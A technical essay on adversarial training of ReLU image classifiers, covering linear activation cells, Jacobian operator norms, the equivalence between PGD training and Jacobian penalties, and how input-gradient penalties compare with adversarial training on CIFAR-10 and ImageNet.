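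After the reply, the first reviewer was satisfied that the paper had examined the problem. The second reviewer suggested a weaker assumption, that only a limited number of neurons switch on or off within the ball.

The doubt seems justified. Roth and colleagues call the correspondence in their experiments approximate, and write that a version of the theorem that allows neurons to switch would be hard to prove, because the effect of crossing a boundary depends on the activation pattern and the exact weights. The estimate above suggests that the ball does not fit inside the cell. In that case, something else has to keep the network close to linear while its neurons switch. If the ball did fit, random noise within the budget could not flip any neuron, and the shared-activation fraction would be exactly 100% for every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$, which would be enough to explain the flat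 stretch in the deviation curves.

The second reviewer's request also bears on cell growth. Under ordinary training, the density of boundaries near the data rises and falls over time, so a comparison of finished networks depends on when training stopped. Curves over training could show whether adversarial training pushes boundaries away from the images or prevents them from gathering there, and whether the cells grow before, during or after the fall in slope.

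A third reviewer thought CIFAR-10 alone was not enough. The SVHN experiment adds evidence about accuracy but not about cells. The additional results for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks also concern accuracy and the direction of the attack. The evidence that adversarial training enlarges cells therefore comes mainly from one small architecture on one dataset. The shaded error bands in the plots show variation between test images, so they don't show how much the result would change after retraining the same network from different starting weights.

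Measuring the inscribed radius directly would not take much computation. It takes about 3,000 forward passes per CIFAR-10 image, so 200 images would need about 600,000, the same as running the network over the 10,000 test images 60 times. Adding the constraints for max-pooling would make the radius exact, and repeating the measurement on several training runs would show whether the difference between ordinary and adversarial training is reliable. The median radius for each training method would then replace the inference from a fraction, and comparing the radius with $\varepsilon$ would settle whether the attack ever stays inside the cell.

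## Why would adversarial training flatten a network and enlarge its cells?

Adversarially trained networks have smaller slopes around images and apparently larger cells, although the training objective includes neither the slope nor the cell boundaries. Roth and colleagues account for the smaller slopes with a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, training on PGD attacks is the same as adding a penalty on the Jacobian. One condition is that the attack never leaves the cell, so the theorem can't explain why cells grow. The explanations for that growth are arguments rather than results, and some of them could also be used to argue that cells should shrink.

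### How far a Jacobian can stretch a perturbation

Inside a cell, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by $J(x)\,\delta$. The $(p,q)$ operator norm of the Jacobian is the largest change that a perturbation of $\ell_p$ size 1 can cause, measured in the $\ell_q$ norm:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q .$$

The norm that bounds the attacker's perturbation determines $p$, while we choose $q$ based on how we want to measure changes in the logits. When $p = q = 2$, the operator norm is the spectral norm.

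The power method finds this value by repeated multiplication. It multiplies a starting direction $v$ by $J$ and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$ in logit space. It then multiplies $u$ by $J^\top$ and scales again to get a better $v$. In a network, multiplying by $J$ is a forward pass with every ReLU frozen, and multiplying by $J^\top$ is back-propagation.

Suppose a network with two inputs and two logits has the Jacobian

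$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and start from $v = (1, 0)$. The forward pass gives $Jv = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The backward pass gives $J^\top u = (5, 4)$, which scales to $(0.78, 0.62)$. The matrix stretches the old direction by a factor of 5 and the new one by 6.67. The true maximum is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, in the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, so a single round has closed most of the gap.

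For other norms, only the scaling changes. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the backward pass replaces each entry of $J^\top u$ by its sign, because a linear function rises most when every input moves by the full amount allowed. The operator norms of this matrix are:

| Norm of the perturbation | Change in $\ell_1$ | Change in $\ell_2$ | Change in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 7 | 5 | 5 |
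| $\ell_2$ | 8.60 (NP-hard) | 6.71 | 6.40 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 12 (NP-hard) | 9.49 (NP-hard) | 9 |

"NP-hard" means that no known method computes the norm efficiently for large matrices in general. In those cases, the iteration can settle on a wrong answer. For example, suppose the budget is $\ell_\infty$, the logits are measured in $\ell_2$, and the iteration starts from $v = (1, -1)$. Then $Jv = (3, -1)$, and multiplying that by $J^\top$ gives $(5, -5)$, whose signs are again $(1, -1)$. The iteration therefore stays at $v$, where the stretch is 3.16, a third of the true maximum. About one in ten random starting points in the square lead to this same wrong answer.

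### The equivalence theorem

The theorem concerns adversarial training in which the attacker tries to move the logits as far as possible:

$$\ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \max_{\|x^* - x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \|f(x^*) - f(x)\|_q .$$

Suppose that the whole ball of permitted perturbations lies inside the cell of $x$. Then $f(x^*) - f(x) = J(x)(x^* - x)$ for every permitted $x^*$. Write $x^* - x = \varepsilon v$, where $v$ has $\ell_p$ size at most 1. Doubling $v$ doubles the change in the logits, so the largest change occurs where $v$ has size exactly 1, and the objective becomes

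$$\ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\, \varepsilon\, \|J(x)\|_{p,q} .$$

This is already the equivalence for a perfect attacker. PGD is not perfect, so Roth and colleagues also show that it takes the same steps as the power method. When both norms are $\ell_2$, one PGD step consists of

$$u_k = \frac{f(x_{k-1}) - f(x)}{\|f(x_{k-1}) - f(x)\|_2}, \qquad v_k = \frac{J(x_{k-1})^\top u_k}{\|J(x_{k-1})^\top u_k\|_2}, \qquad x_k = \Pi(x_{k-1} + \alpha v_k).$$

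The forward pass gives the direction in which the logits have moved so far, and the backward pass gives the change to the input that moves them further in that direction. At $x$ itself the logits have not moved, so $u_k$ is undefined and the attack has to start from a random point.

Now let the step size $\alpha$ go to infinity. The old position $x_{k-1}$ becomes negligible next to $\alpha v_k$, and the projection $\Pi$ puts the new point on the edge of the ball, at $x + \varepsilon v_k$. The next forward pass then gives

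$$f(x + \varepsilon v_k) - f(x) = \varepsilon\, J(x)\, v_k ,$$

and the scaling removes the $\varepsilon$. The backward pass uses the Jacobian at $x_k$, which equals $J(x)$ because no neuron has switched. Each step therefore multiplies by $J(x)$, scales, multiplies by $J(x)^\top$ and scales again, exactly like the power method.

The proof covers all nine combinations of norms in the table. When computing the operator norm is NP-hard, the power method can get stuck at a suboptimal perturbation, and PGD gets stuck at the same one. Both methods then train the network against a stretch smaller than the true operator norm.

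### What the theorem explains

The network is affine within a cell, so if an attacker can't leave the cell, training can limit how far the logits move only by reducing the slope. That accounts for the small singular values that Roth and colleagues measured around images. This argument is a local version of a result they recall for linear regression, where preparing for the worst-case error in the data is the same as penalising the size of the coefficients.

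The theorem assumes an infinite step size, whereas each PGD step in their experiments was a fifth of the budget. This difference probably matters little, because with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, a step of $2\varepsilon$ is enough to reach a corner of the permitted cube from anywhere inside it. When Roth and colleagues increased the training step size, robustness rose at first and then levelled off, even for very large steps.

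A more substantial difference is that they trained against the usual softmax loss, for which $u_k$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. Moving the logits in this direction lowers the correct one and raises the others. The $\ell_q$ loss in the theorem does not depend on the label, so it also penalizes changes that make the correct answer more certain or raise all logits together without changing the prediction.

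In the matrix example, the most-stretched direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, which determines the spectral norm, raises the two logits by 2.1 and 6.4 and so changes the gap between them by 4.2. The direction $(0.20, 0.98)$ has a smaller overall effect on the logits but changes the gap by 5.1. With two classes only the gap matters, so an attacker would prefer the second direction or its opposite. The theorem therefore describes the softmax attack better when the most-stretched direction and the attacker's preferred direction nearly coincide, as they did in the trained networks.

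Roth and colleagues also use the power method to argue that penalising the gradient of the loss, or training on single-step attacks, gives too little protection. Both use a single backward pass from a $u$ determined by the loss, which generally gives a poor approximation to the most-stretched direction. This argument fails with two classes, because the softmax loss then always gives a $u$ proportional to $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, and one backward pass finds the best attack inside the cell. With ten classes, the best $u$ depends on which wrong class is easiest to reach, and further passes can help.

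The remaining condition, that the ball fits inside the cell, probably fails at realistic budgets, but it is sufficient rather than necessary. In the two-neuron network, the $\ell_\infty$ radius of the cell around $x = (1, 0.4)$ is 0.2, so a square with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ has a corner outside the cell. The gradient $(-1, 3)$ has $\ell_1$ norm 4, so the predicted largest change in $f$ is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. This is exact because $f$ changes most at a point of the square that lies inside the cell.

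Roth and colleagues make a similar defence, arguing that a roughly constant Jacobian over the ball is enough and citing the near-linearity of their trained networks as evidence. That is reasonable, but the theorem then assumes near-linearity across the ball, so it can't also explain it.

### An analysis of single training updates

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive the smaller slope differently, using the usual classification loss. They let the step size go to zero, rather than to infinity as Roth and colleagues do, while the number of steps grows so that the product of the two stays fixed at the attack strength $\tau$. Their basic analysis also drops the limit on the size of the perturbation.

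Consider two classes, and let $g = \nabla f$ be the gradient of the gap between the logits. As the attack proceeds, the prediction becomes less certain and the loss steepens, so the perturbation grows exponentially. The rate depends on

$$A = \tau\, H\, \|g\|_2^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $f$. Cheng and colleagues then compute how one update of a layer's weights on the attacked input changes $g$. The sign of $g \cdot \Delta g$ determines whether the slope grows or shrinks:

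$$g \cdot \Delta g_{\text{adv}} = e^{A}\,(g \cdot \Delta g_{\text{ord}}) \;-\; \frac{\eta\,(\ell')^2\,\|g_h\|_2^2}{H}\,\big(e^{2A} - e^{A}\big).$$

Here $\Delta g_{\text{ord}}$ is the change that an ordinary update would make, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$, and $g_h$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the layer's pre-activations. The last term always reduces the slope. The term before it magnifies the ordinary change, so the total can still be positive if ordinary training is making the function steeper at that input. Adversarial training therefore tends to reduce the slope, but not necessarily at every step.

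The pressure weakens quickly as the gradient shrinks. At $x = (1, 0.4)$, $H$ is 0.21 and $\|g\|_2^2$ is 10, so with $\tau = 0.25$ the factor $e^{2A} - e^A$ is 1.21. Halving the gradient with everything else fixed reduces this factor to 0.16. Inputs with steep gradients and uncertain predictions therefore dominate the training. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial training is hard to optimise.

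Cheng and colleagues tested their formula for the difference between adversarial and ordinary updates on 16 networks trained on MNIST, including fully connected and convolutional ones, with and without skip connections. The average relative error was about 10%. But they also assume that the attack hardly changes the activation pattern, because they consider such changes too chaotic to analyse. Their formula does not include the positions of the cell boundaries, so it supports the theorem's account of the slope but, like the theorem, does not cover cell size.

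### A smaller slope in the same cells

The two-neuron network shows how wide this gap is. Halve both output weights, so that

$$f = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Halving the output weights halves the gradient at $x$, from $(-1, 3)$ to $(-0.5, 1.5)$, and every operator norm of the Jacobian. This rescaling doesn't move the cell boundaries. It doesn't move the decision boundary either, because halving $f$ doesn't change its sign. The attack that moved $x$ to $(0.75, 0.65)$ still succeeds, with $f = 0.1$ instead of 0.2.

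The classification loss penalizes this shortcut. If A is the correct answer, $f(x)$ has risen from $-0.8$ to $-0.4$ and the loss from 0.37 to 0.51. But adding an output bias of $-0.4$ restores both values and keeps the smaller slope. At $(0.75, 0.65)$, $f$ is now $-0.3$, and no $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.25 changes the answer at $x$. The network has become more robust at $x$ without moving any cell boundary. The drawback is that inputs where the original $f$ was between 0 and 0.8 have switched from B to A.

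Evidence about decision boundaries is therefore weak evidence about cells. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the decision boundary moves closer to the images throughout ordinary training, and that adversarial training considerably weakens this trend. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), adversarial fine-tuning pushed the decision boundary away from the training points it perturbed and changed the boundary much less around the others. Both results are consistent with a network whose cells grow, but they are equally consistent with the rescaled two-neuron network.

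### Why a slope penalty does not act on the biases

A bias shifts a neuron's boundary without changing the neuron's weights, so changing the biases is the most direct way to enlarge a cell. But a penalty on the logit Jacobian at one input provides no gradient for adjusting them. The biases affect the Jacobian only by switching neurons on or off, so the Jacobian's derivative with respect to every bias is zero except at the switching points. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) derives this for any penalty on the derivatives of the logits in a ReLU network.

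In the two-neuron network, lowering the first neuron's bias from $-1$ to $-1.39$ reduces $z_1$ from 0.4 to 0.01 and shrinks the inscribed $\ell_2$ radius from 0.283 to 0.007. The Jacobian stays at $(-1, 3)$ throughout, so a penalty on the Jacobian doesn't change.

Etmann trained a small network to reproduce a sine curve and plotted its slope at one input while varying a single bias. The plot is flat except for jumps where a neuron switches on or off. Gradient descent uses the derivative, which is zero on the flat stretches and doesn't reflect the jumps. Averaging over a batch of inputs breaks the large jumps into many small ones, which makes training the weights more stable. Averaging doesn't help with the biases, because an average of step functions is still a step function.

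A penalty on the gradient of the loss does have a derivative with respect to the biases, as Etmann also shows, because that gradient is the Jacobian multiplied by a factor that depends on the logits. But adjusting the biases to reduce this factor makes predictions more confident, and need not move boundaries farther from the data point. At $x = (1, 0.4)$, the factor falls if $f$ becomes more negative. Either lowering the first neuron's bias or raising the second's has this effect, but the first change brings that neuron's boundary closer to $x$, while the second moves that neuron's boundary away.

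Under the theorem's conditions, the attack term in adversarial training has the same limitation. If the ball lies inside the cell, the term depends only on $J(x)(x^* - x)$, where the biases cancel. The term can move a boundary by changing the biases only after a boundary has entered the ball, when the theorem no longer applies.

### What changes when the attack crosses a boundary

Suppose an attack moves a distance $T$ in a straight line and crosses one boundary at distance $t$. If the output rises at rate $s_1$ before the boundary and $s_2$ after it, the total change is

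$$s_1 t + s_2 (T - t).$$

The change in the function between the two endpoints depends on where the boundary is. If the function increases at rate 1 before the boundary and rate 3 after it, with $T = 1$, moving the boundary from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the change from 2.2 to 1.8. Training that penalizes this change therefore pushes a boundary away from the starting point when the function is steeper beyond the boundary.

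By the same formula, adversarial training pulls a boundary closer to the data point if the function is flatter beyond it. From $x = (1, 0.4)$, the fast gradient sign attack moves along $(-1, 1)$, and $f$ rises at a rate of 4 until the second neuron turns off at 0.3, then stays constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the total change is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$. Lowering the second neuron's bias by 0.1 moves its boundary in to 0.25 and reduces the change to 1.0, so in this example penalizing the change in output makes the cell smaller.

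Something similar may happen in real networks when the attack is weak. Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps per attack. They tracked $\gamma$, the largest deviation of the loss from its linear approximation within the budget. It was on the order of 10 with one or two steps, and 0.1 with four or more. A weak attack reaches only points that the gradient at $x$ predicts well, so the network can keep the loss low at those points by bending the function just before them. A stronger attack finds the high loss elsewhere in the ball. These results are only indirect evidence about cell boundaries.

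The push should probably outweigh the pull when the attack is strong, because the attacker looks for the largest change and so favours paths along which the function gets steeper. Also, once the slope around $x$ is small, crossing a boundary can hardly make the function any flatter, so almost every boundary that noticeably changes the slope makes it steeper. On this argument, the slope should fall first and the cells should grow afterwards. The push would have little effect on boundaries outside the ball or on those at which the slope barely changes.

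Roth and colleagues' data-dependent penalty also compares two distant points, so results with it can't show whether that comparison is the main reason the cells grow. A more informative experiment would repeat the training with a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ between the points and a larger $\lambda$, keeping $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ the same. The penalty would then depend almost entirely on the slope at $x$. If the cells grew just as much, the comparison of distant points could not be the main cause.

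### Smaller gradients in the hidden neurons

A slope penalty could still enlarge cells by changing the weights. If it also shrinks the gradients of hidden neurons, the ratios $|z_j| / \|\nabla z_j\|$ that determine the inscribed radius rise, provided the pre-activations $z_j$ don't shrink by as large a factor.

They do shrink as much if a first-layer neuron's weights and bias shrink together, and then its boundary doesn't move. Since the Jacobian penalty ignores the biases, it might instead shrink only the weights. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's boundary then moves towards $x$, passes through it when the weights are at 71% of their original size, and recedes on the other side:

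| First neuron's weights | Pre-activation $z_1$ at $x$ | Distance to its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| $(0.8, 0.8)$ | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $-0.30$ | 0.42 |
| $(0.25, 0.25)$ | $-0.65$ | 1.84 |

By the end the boundary is far from $x$, but the neuron is off at $x$ and everywhere nearby. The cell can grow this way because a neuron has stopped contributing there. The second neuron has no bias, so its boundary stays the same distance from $x$ however small its weights become.

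Batch normalisation weakens this explanation for the network in which Roth and colleagues measured activation patterns. Because of the rescaling, the overall size of a neuron's weights no longer affects where its boundary lies. The learned scale $a$ and shift $\beta$ that follow put the boundary $\beta/a$ standard deviations below the neuron's mean. If $\beta = 0.5$ and a penalty shrinks $a$ from 1 to 0.25, the boundary moves from half a standard deviation below the mean to two. For a bell-shaped distribution, the share of inputs below the boundary drops from 31% to 2%. But shrinking $a$ in the hidden layers would do little to reduce a slope penalty, because the next layer's normalisation largely undoes the effect on the network's slope.

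## Does penalising the input gradient enlarge the cells?

Adversarial training reduces a network's slope indirectly, by training on attacked inputs. A gradient penalty instead adds the slope itself to the training loss. Such a penalty can make a network nearly as robust as adversarial training does, but there is evidence of larger cells for only one version, the data-dependent spectral-norm penalty of Roth and colleagues. The version with the best results on large images worked well only with smooth activation functions, and networks that use them have no linear cells.

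### Four ways to penalise the slope

The oldest of these penalties uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\|_2^2 .$$

Etmann traces the input-gradient penalty to Drucker and Le Cun, who derived the training rule in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer. The method is called double backpropagation because a first backward pass computes the input gradient and a second differentiates the length of that gradient with respect to the weights. Lyu and co-workers in 2015, and Ross and Doshi-Velez in 2018, used similar penalties against adversarial examples.

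By the chain rule, the loss gradient is $J(x)^\top u$, where $u$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. The penalty therefore depends on only one combination of the Jacobian's rows, and it shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. For example, if the Jacobian has rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$, as in the previous section, and the first class is correct, a probability of 0.1 for the wrong class gives a loss gradient of $(0.1, 0.5)$, with length 0.51. If that probability falls to 0.01, the length falls to 0.051, although the Jacobian is the same.

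The other three penalties don't depend on the label. One is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. The remaining two are the data-dependent and global spectral-norm penalties that Roth and colleagues compared.

| Penalty | Penalised quantity | Value for the example Jacobian | Network passes per training step |
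|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | $\lVert J^\top u\rVert_2^2$ | 0.26 at a wrong-class probability of 0.1 | 5 |
| Frobenius norm | $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ | 50 | One double backpropagation per class |
| Largest singular value at each input | $\sigma(J)^2$ | 45 | About 22 with ten power-method rounds |
| Global layer norms | $\sum_\ell \sigma(W^\ell)^2$ | Depends only on the weights | 2, plus a little work on each weight matrix |

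The pass counts follow *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which counts two passes for an ordinary training step, five for a loss-gradient penalty and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. Each further PGD step adds two. According to Roth and colleagues, their spectral penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training with the same number of rounds, which gives 22 passes for ten rounds.

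The Frobenius penalty is practical to compute with ten classes but not with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Etmann's algorithm cuts the running time by up to a third for networks such as ReLU networks. A faster option is to draw a random unit vector $v$ in logit space and penalise $\|J^\top v\|_2^2$. For $C$ classes, the average of this quantity over all $v$ is $\|J\|_F^2 / C$, so drawing a new $v$ at every step penalises the squared Frobenius norm on average and takes about as much compute as a loss-gradient penalty.

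The global penalty requires the least compute because the power method runs on the weight matrices rather than on each image. One round per weight update is usually enough. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, suggest that one round every ten updates suffices when the learning rate is small.

Their derivation also shows how much is lost by simplifying the penalty. They begin with a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This bound depends on the steepest slope of the last hidden layer's output anywhere in a ball around the input. To make the penalty easier to compute, they replace this slope with the slope at the input itself, then with the product of the layers' norms, and finally with the sum of the squared norms, which contains no information about the neighbourhood of the input.

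Yang and colleagues exclude the output layer from the sum. In their small network, with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, a penalty that included the output layer mostly shrank the output weights and hardly moved the decision boundary. Penalising only the hidden layer widened the margin. In a ReLU network, shrinking the output weights would also leave the cell boundaries unchanged, but their small network used GELU rather than ReLU, so it had no linear cells to compare.

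Ordinary training may already weakly penalise the input gradient. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a function that reacts little to small changes in those weights must also react little to small changes in the input, unless the weights are large or the input is small. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this to bound the average squared input gradient at the training points in terms of the flatness of the minimum training reaches. In their experiments on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, larger learning rates and smaller batches led to smaller input gradients.

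### The single-step objection

Roth and colleagues object that a loss-gradient penalty amounts to one iteration of the power method, starting from the $u$ given by the loss, while an iterated attack performs many iterations. However, one iteration is enough when there are only two classes.

With three classes, the penalty can be zero even when a short step from the data point causes a misclassification. Suppose the logits at $x$ are $(2, 0, 0)$ and the first class is correct. Moving along one input axis raises the second logit at a rate of 4, lowers the third at the same rate and leaves the first unchanged. The two wrong classes are equally probable at $x$, so their contributions to the loss gradient along this axis cancel, and the gradient there is zero. But a step of 0.6 changes the logits to $(2, 2.4, -2.4)$, so the network predicts the second class. An iterated attack from a random starting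 point finds this step easily, because one wrong class is more probable than the other away from $x$. A spectral penalty would be large here, since the Jacobian's largest singular value is 5.7.

Exact cancellation is contrived, and the amount of partial cancellation in trained networks has to be measured. As evidence, Roth and colleagues report that ten-step attacks point largely in the most-stretched direction, but this does not show how far a single loss gradient points away from that direction. They did not report results for a network trained with a loss-gradient penalty, so their objection is still a prediction.

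They also expect a Frobenius penalty to work less well than a spectral one, because only the largest singular value determines the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation. This objection seems weaker, because with ten logits the Frobenius norm is between one and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the largest singular value, so it can't be small when that value is large. The penalty's main drawback is that it also restricts directions that matter less to an attacker.

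### A loss-gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the loss-gradient penalty on a scale where earlier attempts had been inconclusive or had performed badly. They minimise

$$0.8\;\ell(f(x), y) + 1.2\;\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\;\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\|_1 ,$$

where $\varepsilon = 4/255$ is the attack budget and $s = 0.225$ converts it from pixel values to the network's standardised inputs. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm that limits the attacker. Multiplied by the budget, it gives the rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts for the worst permitted perturbation. In the two-neuron network at $x = (1, 0.4)$, with a budget of 0.25, this prediction is 0.31, while the attack that reaches $(0.75, 0.65)$ actually raises the loss by 0.43.

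Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues mainly used a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations. They started from a pretrained copy and trained it for 100 epochs, either with this penalty or on three-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, then measured its accuracy under AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | At $\varepsilon = 1/255$ (%) | At $2/255$ (%) | At $4/255$ (%) |
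|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

Penalising the input gradient achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch, without attacking any training images. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer residual network and a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training.

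Training a network to have small loss gradients could plausibly cause gradient masking, so the choice of attack matters. AutoAttack guards against this with a gradient-free random search, and its attacks that target particular wrong classes avoid the cancellation in the three-class example. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also computed perturbations on the adversarially trained network and tried them on the penalised one. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.59% under this transferred attack and 54% when the same 100-step PGD used its own gradients. If those gradients were useless to an attacker, we would expect the transferred attack to lower accuracy more.

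These results largely resolve the single-step objection, at least for smooth networks, because one backward pass per image was enough to get most of the benefit of adversarial training.

Training on single-step attacks led to a collapse, but the gradient penalty did not, although both rely on one loss gradient and Roth and colleagues' argument treats them alike. After 57 epochs, a Swin network trained on single-step attacks classified 52% of images correctly under that attack and only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. A network can defeat a weak attack by bending the function just before the attacked point, as Qin and colleagues' results suggested, but that does not reduce a penalty on the slope at $x$.

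The remaining gap between the penalised network and the adversarially trained one appears away from the image. At the clean images, the two networks had gradients of almost the same length. Along the direction of a five-step attack, the gradient grew in both, but faster in the penalised network. This is expected because the penalty acts only at $x$, while adversarial training also acts on the points that the attack reaches.

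### Why ReLU networks respond badly

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then asked why earlier gradient penalties had worked poorly. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with ReLUs, and made copies with every ReLU replaced by a GELU or a SiLU (another smooth function, $z$ times the logistic function of $z$). This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each copy for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version for a fair comparison. They then trained all versions for 50 epochs with the same settings and fixed batch-normalisation statistics.

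| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at $4/255$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

With adversarial training, replacing ReLU with GELU gained one percentage point of robust accuracy. With the gradient penalty, it gained 23.

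The reason lies in the second derivative of the activation function. For one hidden layer with activation function $\phi$, weights $w_j$, biases $b_j$ and output weights $a_j$, the gradient of the output and its derivative with respect to a bias are

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \phi'(z_j)\, w_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \nabla f(x)}{\partial b_j} = a_j\, \phi''(z_j)\, w_j .$$

For a ReLU, $\phi''$ is zero except at the switching point, which is why the slope in Etmann's plot was flat between jumps. Gradient descent can still shrink the weights that appear explicitly in the first formula, but the gradient doesn't include the effect of neurons switching during the step. A step can therefore increase the penalty even when the derivative indicates a decrease.

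Suppose we replace the second neuron's ReLU in the two-neuron network with a GELU. At $x = (1, 0.4)$, the squared length of $\nabla f$ is then 8.86, and lowering that neuron's bias by 0.1 reduces it to 8.02. With the ReLU, the squared length stays at 10 until the bias has fallen by 0.6, then drops to 2 all at once. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the squared length by adjusting this bias with the GELU, but not with the ReLU, because a small change in the bias has no effect.

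Adversarial training avoids most of this difficulty because it never differentiates a slope. It needs only the derivative of the loss at the attacked input, and that loss changes continuously as neurons switch. Non-smoothness may still do some harm. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) derives upper bounds on how much the gradients can change during adversarial training, and interprets the extra terms for the jumps in ReLU networks as evidence of a "more craggy loss landscape". An upper bound doesn't show that the landscape is that rough, and the one-point gain from GELU suggests that any roughness does little harm to adversarial training.

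It is less clear how smooth the activation must be. The second derivative of GELU peaks at 0.80 and that of SiLU at 0.5, while a ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1 at a single point. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of smooth activations with ReLU did not systematically examine the effect of this maximum. SiLU did better than GELU under both training methods in the ResNet-50 experiment, but by less than one percentage point, which is weak evidence.

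Etmann, by contrast, concludes that the jumps are not a big problem in practice, because training averages over a batch. The two findings may be compatible. When the penalty is weak, the classification loss dominates and small errors in the penalty's derivative hardly matter. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training. To train at that strength, even smooth networks needed a very low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The researchers also tested the ReLU network at only one strength, so a weaker penalty might have given a better compromise.

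Slope penalties can still work with ReLUs. Roth and colleagues' spectral penalty made a ReLU network about as robust as adversarial training did. They compared the outputs at $x$ and $x + \varepsilon v$, and this difference changes continuously when a cell boundary between the two points moves. But they say this worked only slightly better than penalising the singular value directly, which suggests that the direct form also trained reasonably well on CIFAR-10.

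### Smaller slope, better linearity, larger cells

The penalised Swin network is flatter and closer to linear around images than the ordinarily trained one. Its average local linearity error over 10,000 validation images was $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $8.2 \times 10^{-6}$ after adversarial training and $3.55 \times 10^{-3}$ after ordinary training. Both robust networks have errors about two orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's.

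The smaller slope could account for all of this. The average length of the loss gradient was 28.7 in the ordinary network and 0.31 in both robust ones. Dividing the ordinary network's loss by 93 would shrink its gradient by the same factor and, because the linearity error is a squared quantity, would reduce that error by a factor of more than 8,000. The measured errors fell by factors of only about 190 and 430. The comparison is rough because a few images with very large values dominate these averages.

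The normalised curvature is better evidence that the slope is also steadier. It is the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction, divided by the length of the loss gradient, so rescaling the loss doesn't change it. It averaged about $10^4$ in the ordinary network, 2.15 with the gradient penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training. But it would be of little use for finding the cells of a ReLU network. The second derivatives of the logits are zero inside every cell, so the curvature at an image comes only from the softmax loss, however close the nearest cell boundary is.

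For the cells themselves, the evidence is much thinner.

| Penalty | Slope around images | Deviation from linearity | Cells around images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | Much smaller | Much smaller, measured on the loss | No measurement found |
| Frobenius norm | Smaller by design | No measurement found | No measurement found |
| Largest singular value at each input | Smaller | Smaller | More neurons keep their state under perturbation |
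| Global layer norms | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | No enlargement reported |

Even the positive result in the third row comes from the two-point form of the penalty, which also depends on the network's output beyond the cell of $x$. Theory gives little reason to expect a penalty on the slope at $x$ alone to push boundaries away. In a ReLU network, such a penalty gives the biases no training signal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that if one instead penalises the gradient of the output with respect to an internal representation, the layers that compute the representation get no signal from the penalty either, so the penalty can't move the representation away from a nearby boundary. Smooth activations restore the signal, but not necessarily in a helpful direction. In the GELU example, the penalty pushes the second neuron's bias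 down, and in the ReLU network a lower bias brings that neuron's boundary closer to $x$ until the neuron turns off.

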